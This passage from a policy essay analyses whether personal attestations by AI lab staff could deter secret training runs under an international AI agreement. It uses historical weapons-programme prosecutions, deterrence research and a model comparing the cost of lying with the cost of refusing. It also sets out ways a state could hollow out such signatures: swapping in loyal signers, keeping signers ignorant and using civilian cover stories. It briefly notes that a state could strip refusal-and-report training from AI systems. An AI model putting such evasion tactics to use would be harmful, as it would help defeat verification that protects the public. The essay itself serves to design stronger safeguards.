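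Basson, now 75, faces four charges and could be struck off, but he still runs a busy cardiology practice in Cape Town. He was due to present Project Coast at a ticketed event in September 2026. The Southern Africa Litigation Centre condemned the event in *SALC condemns platforming of “Dr Death” and Project Coast abuses* (2026).

A professional register is still an interesting model for attestations because the body that keeps it can act without a prosecutor and can punish breaches of international rules that never became domestic crimes. The 2013 committee found that Basson had broken international protocols and conventions, according to Daily Maverick, and it rejected his defence that he was following orders. But most countries have no such register for AI engineers, and a state-controlled licence would be no protection while the government giving the orders was in power.

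South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before the 1994 election, and no prosecutor charged any of the staff for building them. The worry afterwards was what the staff might do with their knowledge. Sixteen employees who had lost their jobs threatened to reveal secrets unless they received more money, and their former employer went to court to stop them.

In 2004 South African police arrested engineers who had helped to build enrichment equipment for Libya's weapons programme. One of them, Gerhard Wisser, had earlier supplied South Africa's own enrichment programme, and nobody had prosecuted him for that. The new government prosecuted him for the Libyan work, and in 2007 he pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence.

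### Libya: disarmament first, revolution later

Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical programmes in December 2003, but Muammar Gaddafi stayed in power for nearly eight more years, so the 2003 agreement provides no evidence about deferred liability. Gaddafi had no reason to punish people for work he had ordered, and he needed them to show inspectors what they had built. Britain and the United States helped some of them find civilian projects.

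In March 2011, the European Union sanctioned Matuq Mohammed Matuq, who had overseen Libya's nuclear programme and was by then the minister responsible for utilities. It cited his past involvement in suppressing dissent. Rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi later that year. In July 2015, a Tripoli court sentenced nine of Gaddafi's officials to death for crimes connected with the attempt to crush the uprising. There is no public record of a Libyan court trying anyone for secret weapons work.

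This is weak evidence about what a stable new government would do, because Libya soon split between rival authorities and militias, and its courts had trouble trying anyone safely. Still, a signer can't assume that if her government falls, the next one will have an orderly justice system.

### Syria: an arrest over sarin attacks

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. On 15 July 2026 Syria's interior ministry announced the arrest of Colonel Ahmad Habib Ali, a chemical weapons specialist, in Latakia province. The ministry says he was responsible for sarin stores and production at a site called Unit 417. According to Shafaq News' *Damascus arrests ex-official linked to sarin production* (2026), the ministry also accuses him of helping to supervise production of about 20 250-kilogram sarin bombs, which Assad's forces allegedly used in attacks between 2013 and 2017.

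Reports differ about how senior he was. Shafaq News says he headed the Scientific Studies and Research Center, the institute behind the chemical programme. The state news agency's report, *Syria's Interior Ministry arrests former regime official over sarin weapons program* (Jairoudieh, 2026), calls him a former senior official there. No verdict against him had been reported by late November.

The public trials of Assad's officials began only in April 2026, with Atef Najib, a former security chief accused of crimes against civilians during the 2011 uprising, so Ali's case could take years. If it reaches court, it will be a better precedent than Basson's because a successor government would be trying a weapons specialist for his technical work, although the allegation again concerns bombs that killed people.

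Syria also has a diplomatic reason to pursue him. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 after concluding that Assad's forces had used chemical weapons. It restored them a few days before the arrest, according to *Syria arrests former Assad-era official in charge of sarin stockpiles* (Al-Janidi and Sio, 2026). A new government that wants other states' trust can show good faith by putting the old government's people on trial. The technical chief could be prosecuted for the same reason if her country's new leaders wanted to repair its standing in an AI agreement.

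### Why the East German prosecutions succeeded

The strongest evidence for deferred liability comes from East Germany, although it concerns a border guard rather than a weapons scientist. In February 1972 the 20-year-old guard, identified in court papers as K.-H.W., shot Manfred Weylandt, who was trying to swim across the Spree to West Berlin. The guard's superiors rewarded him. In 1993, after German reunification, a Berlin court convicted him and gave him a suspended sentence of a year and ten months.

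The people who had run the border system received longer terms. Heinz Kessler, the former defence minister, got seven and a half years, and his deputy, Fritz Streletz, got five and a half. Egon Krenz, the last Communist leader, got six and a half.

All four complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their acts had not been crimes under the law of the time. The Court ruled against them on 22 March 2001, unanimously for the three leaders and by 14 votes to three for the guard. It noted that East Germany's written law and constitution protected life, and that the country had ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. The secret orders and official practice at the border contradicted that law and couldn't replace it. The Court said that even an ordinary soldier couldn't blindly obey orders that so flagrantly violated that law.

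Part of this reasoning fits the technical chief well, because her government's secret orders also contradict its published law. If false attestation was already a crime in her country when she signed, a later court could say that the ministry's instructions never changed the law. The word "flagrantly" would be harder to apply, because the Court put great weight on the right to life, and a false form doesn't obviously violate that right.

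The prosecutions also succeeded for practical reasons. Each shooting left a body and usually a report, and the border troops' files survived. West Germany already had a complete legal system, so after reunification the cases went to judges and prosecutors who had no part in the East German government. South Africa, by contrast, tried Basson before a judge who had served under apartheid.

West Germany had been collecting evidence since 1961, when it set up an office in Salzgitter to record killings and other abuses in East Germany, mostly from the accounts of refugees and released prisoners. The office eventually had tens of thousands of entries. Erich Honecker, the East German leader, demanded its closure in 1980, so it evidently bothered him. It is harder to say whether it led any guard to miss on purpose. Several West German states stopped paying for the office in the late 1980s because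 they thought it was out of date, which shows how badly people can judge whether a government will last.

An AI agreement could easily copy the Salzgitter registry, where West Germany recorded abuses by the East German state. The inspectorate would already hold every signed form in Vienna, outside the ordering state's reach, and it could also keep testimony from people who left the lab. These records would survive even if a ministry shredded its own copy of an order.

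Even with these advantages, in what was probably the best-prepared transition of the twentieth century, few East Germans went to prison. In *Die Strafverfolgung von DDR-Unrecht* (2007), Marxen, Werle and Schäfter report that prosecutors investigated roughly 100,000 people and charged about 1,700. Courts convicted around 750, and fewer than 50 received a prison sentence that wasn't suspended, or about one in 2,000 of those investigated. Krenz's imprisonment was therefore unusual, but the figure understates the risk to someone with a clear case against her, because many investigations concerned minor or mistaken complaints.

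### Why new governments keep the scientists

A new government that finds a secret weapons programme usually needs the people who built it. They know where the material is, how to destroy it safely and which foreign companies helped. The government also has to worry that they will sell what they know. Prosecuting them makes both problems worse, because a scientist facing trial has a reason to keep quiet or leave the country.

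Victorious foreign powers have also chosen not to punish weapons scientists. After the Second World War, the United States gave members of Unit 731 immunity in exchange for their data. The unit, part of the Japanese army, had killed thousands of people in biological weapons experiments. If governments will forgo punishment for those crimes, they will surely forgo it for a false attestation.

A successor government sometimes wants to keep its predecessor's weapons work secret. Russia inherited much of the Soviet chemical weapons programme and continued some of its work. In 1992 it arrested Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had publicly disclosed the development of new nerve agents, and charged him with revealing state secrets. It did not prosecute the colleagues who had kept silent. It dropped the case against Mirzayanov in 1994.

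These incentives would probably be stronger for AI. A new government would inherit the model that the hidden run produced, and the technical chief might be one of the few people who understood what it could do. Even ministers who had opposed the run might want to use the model, or at least keep a rival from getting a copy. Offering her a job would be an easy way to do both.

The case for prosecution is stronger when the new government wants to give the model up and regain other countries' trust. Even then, it may learn more by promising her leniency in return for a full account, though such an offer gets little from someone who doubts she would otherwise go to prison. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant amnesty to people who disclosed their political crimes. Basson testified but refused to apply for amnesty, which turned out to be a sensible gamble because the prosecutors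 lost.

### Has anyone been punished for the false declaration alone?

Iraqi weapons scientists and officials apparently were not prosecuted for lying to weapons inspectors after the regime fell. Rihab Taha, an Iraqi biological weapons scientist, misled UN inspectors for years and was never charged. Hossam Mohammed Amin, the Iraqi general who handled Iraq's 2002 weapons declaration, spent more than two years in American custody and was also released without a trial.

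Libya's 2004 declaration was supposed to cover all its chemical weapons. After Gaddafi's government fell, the new authorities told the OPCW in late 2011 about stocks he had left out, including several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent. No prosecution followed over the false declaration. Syria's 2013 declaration was also incomplete, but the ministry's published accusations against Ali concern sarin, not the declaration.

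One reason there were no convictions is that governments made these declarations, and no individual had certified them under a law that made lying a crime. Personal attestations are meant to fill that gap, so the absence of convictions doesn't prove that such a law would fail.

The East German doping case shows which offence prosecutors pursued when they had a choice. The state secretly gave athletes steroids, in breach of international rules. Scientists helped hide this from international officials by testing athletes before they travelled, so that those who might fail a test abroad could stay at home. In 2000 a Berlin court convicted Manfred Ewald, the head of the sports system, and Manfred Höppner, its leading doctor on doping. Both received suspended sentences for complicity in causing bodily harm to the athletes, not for deceiving foreign testers.

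The best precedent for punishing the lie itself is the prosecution of East German officials for election fraud. In May 1989 officials announced that nearly 99% of voters had supported the official list of candidates in local elections. Civil rights activists had watched the counting at many polling stations, and their totals didn't match. Falsifying an election result was a crime under East Germany's criminal code. After the government fell, courts convicted several officials, including Wolfgang Berghofer, the mayor of Dresden, and Hans Modrow, the city's former party chief, who later became prime minister. Berghofer received a one-year suspended sentence and a fine. Modrow initially received only a warning, but in 1995 a court replaced it with a nine-month suspended sentence.

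Nobody died because of those false figures, and the officials had done what the ruling party expected of them. Their convictions show that officials can be punished later for a false official statement when the lie was already a domestic crime and outsiders had kept their own count. An AI agreement can provide for both conditions. Public anger would be harder to reproduce, because East Germans had lost their own votes, while the technical chief lied to foreigners and may have helped her country. The penalty in Dresden was also mild enough that a signer under pressure from a ministry might well risk it.

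## What the threat of foreign or later punishment is worth to a signer

State hackers and weapons scientists rarely went to prison for work their governments had ordered. A small risk can still deter people if they fear it enough, so whether the threat deters a signer depends partly on how people respond to unlikely, distant punishments. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary crime, and some from international courts that try officials for atrocities.

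### Certainty, severity and delay

Criminologists distinguish between how likely a punishment is, how harsh it is and how soon it comes. The likelihood seems to matter most. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, concluded that lengthening already long prison sentences has a modest effect at best. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of another of Nagin's reviews, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

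In a later chapter, Nagin's *Deterrence* describes five studies of prison as convincing. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail gave people a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. Californians who faced at least 25 years for a third serious crime had about 20% fewer arrests than comparable people who didn't. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida barely changed their behaviour at 18, when adult penalties begin. In a national survey, young men thought jail for car theft became about five percentage points more likely when they reached adulthood, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

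This suggests that the threat of a long sentence abroad would do little to deter the technical chief, because the punishment is severe but unlikely. The ministry's threat is much more like the one that made people pay their fines, because the ministry will know by the end of the day whether she has signed and can punish her within the week.

The evidence on delay is thinner. In *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler (2024) studied speed cameras in a town near Prague, where a backlog delayed some tickets by as long as three months. They later had the town send other tickets early or late at random. Drivers became 34% to 44% less likely to speed after receiving a ticket, and late tickets worked as well as prompt ones. When Dušek and Traxler surveyed scholars of crime, 48% said swiftness plays a major role in deterrence, yet more than half said the evidence was scarce or that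 they knew of none. *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, which covers 41 police areas in England and Wales, however, found that the speed of punishment affected theft.

Ten years, rather than three months, might pass before a new government opens the ministry's files, so it matters how much people discount a future penalty. *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2016) estimates this from reoffending after a mass pardon in Italy. On average, a year's delay cut the weight that offenders gave to a punishment by about a quarter. At that rate, a penalty ten years away has only about 5% of the force of an immediate one. *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia* similarly takes the small response to adult penalties at 18 to suggest that potential offenders are "extremely impatient, myopic, or both".

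The head of an AI lab's technical staff plans projects that take years, so she is probably more patient than the average Italian prisoner. She may also weigh risks more carefully than a teenager who steals a car. The comparison below therefore uses a lower discount rate of 10% a year.

### Whether international courts deter officials

Research on the International Criminal Court (ICC) covers people more like the signer, since many of them act for a state. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, examined 101 countries that had experienced civil war, using data from 1989 to 2011. They estimated that a government that had joined the court would deliberately kill about 47% fewer civilians than one that had not. Killings also fell as the court opened more inquiries and issued more arrest warrants.

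Jo and Simmons attribute this to two kinds of deterrence. Officials may fear a trial (prosecutorial deterrence) or the loss of foreign aid and support at home (social deterrence). Joining the court was associated with a larger drop in killings in countries that received more aid and in countries where the number of human rights groups was growing.

In 2003 Jack Goldsmith and Stephen Krasner called the idea that the International Criminal Court might save lives "wishful thinking", and in 2013 Kate Cronin-Furman argued that the chance of capture was too low and the penalties too mild to deter much. Jo and Simmons's 2016 estimates could overstate the court's effect on governments, because governments may join when they are already becoming less violent. They compared similar countries to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that the method can't account for differences they didn't observe.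 In a 2017 correction, they reported that duplicate entries had distorted their results for rebel groups. The corrected figures suggest that rebels may kill more civilians after their country joins, while the results for governments didn't change.

Other researchers disagree about whom the court deters. The political scientist Geoff Dancy surveys their work in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* (2024). One study found that the court might deter rebels but not governments, perhaps because rebels have been easier to arrest. Another found that its interventions may worsen sexual violence by government forces.

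Dancy also did his own analysis of all countries from 1989 to 2020. An ICC investigation was associated with about 370 fewer civilian deaths a year in the country investigated, but joining the court had no clear effect. The finding on joining may differ from Jo and Simmons's because he included peaceful countries and counted killings by rebels as well as governments. Investigations and trials showed no consistent deterrent effect in other countries, but more and longer sentences were associated with fewer killings worldwide. Dancy argues that severity does little to deter and that sentences come too late to change anyone's view of the risk, so he thinks they work mainly by teaching people what the world condemns. That is reasonable, but his figures can't rule out that sentences work through fear of punishment.

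The threat of punishment seems to grow when investigators focus on a particular country, which is the most useful pattern for an AI agreement. In the former Yugoslavia, according to Dancy, men such as Ratko Mladić started to worry about the international tribunal around 1997, once arrests became more common. An inspectorate's formal inquiry into a named lab might therefore frighten signers more than a law nobody has yet used. But inspectors need some reason to suspect a lab, and the ministry will try hard to avoid giving them one.

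Like the studies of sanctions, this research measures results for whole countries, so it can't show whether any individual refused an order.

### When lying costs less than refusing

A simple model puts the foreign and domestic threats on the same scale, measured in years of liberty. The signer lies if L is smaller than R, where

L = the sum, over all the threats, of p × q × s ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

R = a × b

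The symbols have these meanings:

- L is the expected cost of lying.
- R is the expected cost of refusing.
- p is the chance of the event that makes a penalty possible, such as the discovery of the hidden run or the fall of the government.
- q is the chance that the penalty follows once that event has happened.
- s is the size of the penalty. A year in prison counts as one, and she has to judge how many years in prison would be as bad as any other penalty.
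- r is her annual discount rate, here 10%.
- t is the delay in years before the penalty begins.
- a is the chance that the ministry imprisons her for refusing.
- b is the length of that imprisonment in years.

Suppose the technical chief thinks there is a 50% chance that refusing would put her in prison at once for five years. R is then 0.5 × 5, or 2.5 years.

On the other side, the signer could face a foreign trial, a listing and deferred liability. She thinks there is a 30% chance that outsiders will discover the run and her part in it. She also thinks the government has a 3% chance of falling each year, which makes the chance that it falls within 20 years 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. These inputs and the others in the table are invented for illustration.

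| Threat | p | q | s (years) | t (years) | Expected cost (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign trial | 30% | 5% | 10 | 5 | 0.09 |
| Listing | 30% | 50% | 1 | 3 | 0.11 |
| Deferred liability | 46% | 2% | 5 | 10 | 0.02 |

For the foreign trial, 0.3 × 0.05 × 10 gives 0.15 years, which falls to 0.09 when divided by 1.1⁵. The three threats add up to 0.22 years, less than three months, compared with two and a half years for refusing, so she signs.

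More determined foreign prosecutors wouldn't change her mind. If she were certain to go to prison abroad once the run was discovered, L would rise to about 1.99, still below 2.5. If discovery were certain but the chance of arrest stayed at 5%, L would be only 0.70. A longer foreign sentence would have even less effect, since with the other inputs unchanged it would have to exceed 250 years before refusing became the better choice.

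The model counts every year of a sentence equally once the sentence begins. Discounting the later years as well would lower the estimated penalty for refusing to about 2.1 and the estimated penalty from the foreign trial to about 0.06, but would not change her decision.

### Using the measured rates

Real cases provide rough substitutes for some of the invented inputs. Police had arrested about 8% of the charged state hackers who weren't serving officers, and the intelligence officer Yanjun Xu served about six and a half years before his exchange. Replacing 5% and ten years with these figures gives an expected penalty of 0.10 for a foreign trial, almost the same as before. This overstates the deterrent, because the 8% covers only people whom prosecutors had charged.

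Deferred liability carries almost no expected punishment when estimated from the prosecutions over abuses in East Germany. About one in 2,000 of the people investigated received an unsuspended prison term. Using that rate instead of 2% reduces the expected punishment to about four hours. That rate is too low for someone whose signature is on the evidence, but even the rate among those charged, about 3%, gives only 0.03 years, or about 11 days.

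The nearest measured rate for listings comes from SPND, the Iranian weapons research organisation, where the United States sanctioned roughly 1% of employees in 2019. At that rate, the threat of a listing would be worth 0.002 years instead of 0.11. The technical chief is much easier to identify than most of those employees, so 50% may be closer to the truth for her. With the measured figures for arrests, time served and East German prison terms, the total would be 0.21 years at the 50% rate and 0.10 at the 1% rate, compared with 0.22 in the invented example.

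Past cases can't show how likely discovery is, because nobody knows how many programmes stayed secret. The 3% chance of regime change is also a guess, and it would vary greatly between countries.

Changing the discount rate would still leave the total in the original example far below 2.5. The total would fall to about 0.10 if she were as impatient as the Italian offenders, and rise to 0.35 if she didn't discount the future at all.

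### Why cheap refusal matters more than harsher punishment

Now suppose the expected penalty for refusing is only 0.2 years, perhaps because she thinks the ministry has just a 4% chance of imprisoning her for five years. The foreign and later threats still total 0.22 years, which is now slightly more than the penalty for refusing, so she refuses. If she thought the chance of a listing after discovery was 35% instead of 50%, she would sign.

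Doubling the foreign sentence from ten years to twenty adds 0.09 to the signer's expected penalty for lying. Halving the ministry's 50% chance of imprisoning her cuts her expected penalty for refusing by 1.25, which narrows the gap between the two penalties about 13 times as much. This advantage disappears when the expected penalty for refusing is already small, because halving a penalty of 0.2 removes only 0.1. Governments designing an agreement should therefore first try to make refusal safer, for instance through asylum, and then consider longer sentences.

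Leniency for signers who come forward matters even more after they have signed one false attestation, because refusing to sign the next quarter's would by itself remove only a small part of their risk of punishment abroad.

### Overconfidence, loyalty, shame and belief

The model uses the signer's beliefs, which may be wrong. *Arrested Development* reports that several studies found no link between people's actual risk of punishment and the risk they perceived. Some leading deterrence scholars dispute what those results mean. If the technical chief trusts the ministry's security and puts the chance of discovery at 10% instead of 30%, the total cost of lying drops from 0.22 to 0.09, whatever the true risk is.

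A few vague remarks from a ministry can make a signer overestimate the danger she faces at home. Foreign governments have a harder time making her fear punishment, because people may not take their threats seriously until they have arrested somebody.

Loyalty and belief in the cause could easily matter more than anything in the table. If the signer thinks the hidden run will protect her country from a dangerous rival, she may be willing to suffer for it. Her loyalty would be worth 0.25 years in the model if she would accept even three months in prison for the project, and that is more than all the foreign and later threats combined. Dancy similarly suggests that people who commit atrocities act more from obedience and their group's norms than from calculation. The signer's lab is far less violent, but members of a small team working in secret on something they consider vital may also come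 to care more about each other's approval than about the law.

Shame can add to the threat of punishment. Nagin notes that censure by family and friends, and the resulting loss of standing, can hurt an offender far more than the formal penalty and may begin with the arrest. Scher, writing about AI, expects forbidden research to acquire a strong stigma. The effect on a signer depends largely on whose opinion she cares about, since her colleagues at home might consider a false attestation patriotic even if it appalled her foreign co-authors. Nobody outside the project can shame her until the run becomes known.

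Some people also hate lying, even when nobody will find out. For someone who would rather spend a year in prison than sign a false statement, that aversion deters lying as much as a year's sentence would, which is more than four times the effect of foreign or later punishment. The two together still don't outweigh a punishment of 2.5 years for refusing to sign, but they would outweigh one year. Choosing honest signers could therefore strengthen an agreement more than tougher penalties would, though the government that wants to cheat may be the one choosing them.

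### How the same threats look to the state

A threat that seldom changes one person's mind can still be a problem for a government that needs several people to sign. If five people must sign and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A cautious minister might hesitate at that, especially if a refusal could lead to a leak.

Somebody who has signed a false form once will probably do so again, so most of the state's risk of a refusal comes in the first quarter. If the signers instead made new, independent decisions every quarter, the chance of at least one refusal within a year would be 88%.

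Shared pressure from the ministry makes the signers' choices correlated, though perhaps not completely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared warning leads all five to make the same decision, with a 10% chance that they all refuse, and a 50% chance that they decide separately, each with a 10% chance of refusing. The chance of at least one refusal is then about 25%, compared with 41% if they always decided separately. There seems to be no published measurement of how closely such signers' decisions are linked, so the 50% split is only an illustration.

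Putting the same pressure on all five signers makes a refusal less likely, but the resulting correlation between their decisions also carries some risk for the ministry. If the signers act as one, a refusal means that all five refuse, and replacing five senior people at once is much harder to hide than replacing one. Each signer may also be safer in a group, since the project probably couldn't continue with all five in prison.

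## How a state can make the signature empty

A ministry that fears a refusal can avoid asking anyone who might refuse. It can give the job to someone loyal, keep the signers from learning about the run, or do the work at a state laboratory that no attestation covers. In the last two cases, threats against signers are useless, because signers aren't lying when they deny a violation they don't know about.

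### Replacing the signer

Suppose the technical chief refuses to sign, so the ministry turns to her deputy, who owes his career to the ministry and signs the same afternoon. If the agreement requires only that "a senior employee" sign, the chief can keep her job and nobody abroad will learn that she refused.

Drafters can make it harder for a state to swap signers by defining the signers by function. Whoever approves the lab's computing budget and whoever assigns engineers to training runs would have to sign the form, so the ministry couldn't change who signs without reassigning an experienced manager. It could still give a deputy the title and leave the real decisions to an official who never signs. Inspectors could compare the titles with the lab's records of who approved large computing jobs, and the ministry would then have to falsify those records too.

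The agreement can also require the lab to report every change of signer, and to send the departing signer to the inspectorate for an interview before the replacement's first form counts. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider interviews simple and well supported by precedent, but of unclear effectiveness because that depends on how well accomplices can lie. A departing signer with children at home has good reason to lie, since the state could punish them. The ministry would still have to explain her absence if she didn't attend the interview.

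A government can get around an attestation requirement by choosing loyal signers years before it orders a violation. The Soviet Communist Party had a system for choosing loyal people, the *nomenklatura*, a list of posts that nobody could fill without a party committee's approval. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) quotes a historian who says the list covered institute directors, laboratory heads and even institute librarians. Anyone senior enough to sign an attestation would already have passed a political check.

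### Keeping the signer ignorant

The ministry could also leave the technical chief in place and tell her nothing. It borrows eight of her engineers for what it calls a weather-forecasting project, takes a copy of the lab's code and trains the model at its own sites. She signs a statement that the lab took part in no undeclared run, and she believes it. The ministry might argue that the statement is true, since the engineers were working for the weather office.

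A rule that treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge doesn't help here, because the ministry did all the deceiving. A better remedy is a form that makes her check, by requiring her to list every employee on loan, every copy of code or model files that left the lab, and every block of chip-hours she couldn't account for. The managers below her would sign for their own teams. Baker and colleagues also suggest letting employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence, so that an engineer who knew about the run could recognise a false claim.

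These checks force the ministry to invent a story for each loan and each copy, and inspectors can test those stories. But the checks can't make the signer responsible for believing a convincing lie. If the law punished signers for honest mistakes, sensible people would turn the post down or qualify their statements so heavily that the form became worthless.

### A weapons programme with a civilian name

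The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned biological weapons, in April 1972. By then it had already decided to expand its own programme using the new techniques of genetic engineering. It combined a state organisation, secrecy and loyal managers to keep the programme going for two decades after signing.

Zilinskas traces Biopreparat, the organisation at the centre of the expansion, to a top-secret edict of 1971. To outsiders it appeared to be a civilian enterprise. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, which gave new institutes an ordinary reason to exist. Biopreparat's main sites included Obolensk and Lyubuchany near Moscow, Koltsovo in Siberia, and an institute in Leningrad. The Defence Ministry had its own laboratories at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk.

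The Soviet biological weapons programme had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because, unlike them, it was about to become illegal. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions. They learned what they knew of the wider plans partly from military colleagues who talked while they worked or relaxed together. When Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed former scientists, none could say from direct knowledge how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. Many of them could therefore have signed a narrowly worded form, such as "I know of no plan to use disease as a weapon", without lying.

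They did know that their work was secret and offensive, so the state gave them a reason for it. All the scientists from secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In fact President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, and journalists had watched the weapons being destroyed. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude. But a ministry that wanted a false attestation would find a story like this useful, because a signer who thinks the other side is already cheating will feel much less guilty about signing falsely.

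### What Soviet officials told foreigners and each other

In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes papers showing that officials discussed the story again in December 1989 and decided to keep it. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, had defected to Britain.

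In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. It sent the draft to 15 people. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that an exchange would contradict everything the government had said about never having biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day, calling it "unfortunate". Two party officials complained that the deputy foreign minister had no right to disclose such information even to the people on his list.

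The American and British ambassadors protested about the programme in May. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the party leadership, sent President Gorbachev an account of the programme. Hoffman calls the account very selective and concludes that officials were lying to the world, to each other and even to the president.

In July a group of officials met twice in Zaikov's office to write talking points for Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister. The points he took to his American counterpart, James Baker, included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." The papers show that Shevardnadze knew about the concealment. He later alluded to the episode in his memoirs and added that lying is "always unproductive".

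### What the visitors saw in 1991

The first American and British visits took place in January 1991, after long negotiations. *Planning a Plague*, a press account that draws on US officials, says the team visited four sites and found aerosol chambers and signs of explosive testing, while its hosts kept to the cover story.

David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later described some of the excuses. At Obolensk, officials closed the plague laboratories to the visitors on the pretext of quarantine and argued over access to a chamber built for explosions. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the milling machines were for grinding salt.

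Hoffman notes that the visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived. The cover story had held up in writing for years, but it did badly with specialists who could look at the equipment and talk to junior staff. That is a good argument for letting inspectors question people who never sign an attestation. But Pasechnik's information guided the specialists, and without it they might never have known which buildings to ask about.

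President Yeltsin admitted to the offensive programme in April 1992. Russian officials then declared to the United Nations that all such work had stopped on the day of his decree. The Spectator (1993) reported evidence that the deceit was continuing.

### Making a minister sign for everything else

A lab's attestation covers only that lab. To cover a secret state laboratory, an agreement could require a government minister to certify that no public body is carrying out a forbidden run anywhere in the country, including at undeclared sites.

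The Soviet record shows two ways a signature could fail. Gorbachev might have signed without knowing all the facts, because the people who briefed him left things out. Shevardnadze would presumably have signed knowing the statement was false, since he was willing to say the same thing to Baker. Nothing in the form can deal with the second problem, but it could deal with the first by requiring the minister to get written answers from the heads of the armed forces and the intelligence services, who would then be liable too.

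The minister's signature is still worth requiring, because the minister may have given the order and signing puts them at risk alongside the technical chief. Governments also can't replace a minister as quietly as they can a lab manager. The signature should come from the minister responsible for defence or technology, since a serving foreign minister has personal immunity abroad.

### Iraqi signatures under threat of death

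Iraq made its own scientists sign statements about banned weapons, with a harsher penalty than any AI agreement would include. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, described several rounds of them in its 2004 report:

- In 1993 an employee of the state's military-industrial commission signed an affidavit acknowledging that he was under orders to obey the UN's restrictions and that the penalty for disobeying was death. He signed similar ones in 1994–95 and 1999.
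- In 1995, after Hussein Kamel, the head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, about 500 scientists and nuclear officials signed promises not to hide equipment or documents.
- In 1996 weapons scientists had to agree to hand over any weapons documents in their houses, and could face execution if they didn't. Five years earlier Kamel had indicated that he would order scientists to hide evidence of the biological programme in their homes.
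- In 1997 the minister in charge of the commission, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, ordered his employees to certify that they had no such documents or equipment. The penalty was again death.

Only the last was an attestation in the full sense, because it stated a fact that could be false when the employee signed. It seems to have worked, since scientists gave up rooms full of documents. But the documents went to Huwaysh's commission, which passed them to the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors, and Huwaysh said he wasn't sure what the office did with them. In 1998 Saddam Hussein set up a committee under the same office to purge records of past weapons programmes so that inspectors wouldn't find them. A government that collects signed statements for itself may only be using them to gather evidence of its own violations.

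The signatures also did not restrain the people who demanded them. According to the report, in 2000 Huwaysh authorised the repair of two fuel mixers that inspectors had disabled, possibly to make missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed.

Much of this evidence comes from former officials, some of them in custody. Huwaysh also had an interest in looking like an enforcer of UN rules, and the Iraq Survey Group warned that Iraqis facing trial might change their accounts. Still, the affidavits are another reason to file attestations directly with the inspectorate, along with any documents the signers disclose.

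### How many people a hidden project needs

Every method of evasion is easier if few people know about the run. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers that introduced three AI models. OpenAI's GPT-4 had 287 (85 of them "core" contributors), leaving out staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computers. Meta's Llama 3 had 529 (222 core), and Google's Gemini had 1,254 (712 core).

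The developers defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out many potential witnesses, such as the people who build and maintain data centres. The lists also include people a secret project wouldn't need, because it has no product to release.

Suppose, using an invented figure, that each person who knows about a run independently has a 1% chance a year of telling someone abroad. With 287 people, the chance that at least one tells someone within a year is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94%. With 85 people it is about 57%, and with 20 it is about 18%.

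The Soviet case suggests that 1% could be far too high for a closed country. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet its first defector, Pasechnik, left 18 years after the edict that created it. If only 1,000 employees at any time knew enough to expose the programme (another guess), the rate was about one in 18,000 a year. At that rate, a project of 287 people would have less than a 2% chance of exposure in a year. AI researchers in most countries can travel and call colleagues abroad, which Soviet weapons scientists mostly couldn't, so the true rate is probably between that and 1%. Baker and colleagues expect a cheating state to lower it by using a small, vetted group kept under surveillance.

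Automation also reduces the number of people a project needs. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic produced this figure itself, using its own models to make the ratings, and it covers work that people supervise. OpenAI said the same month that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. A project that started now could probably manage with fewer people than are on the contributor lists, which date from 2023 and 2024, but neither claim means that a ministry could run a frontier project with 20 people today.

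Scher expects that once AI systems are good enough at research, a secret project will need only computing power. The witnesses would then mostly be the people who build, supply and run the data centre, and a few managers. An agreement that takes signatures only from researchers would miss most of these people, so it should include whoever controls large numbers of chips. Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and try to report them. A state could remove that training, but it would need people to do so, and they could talk.

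### When a replacement is visible

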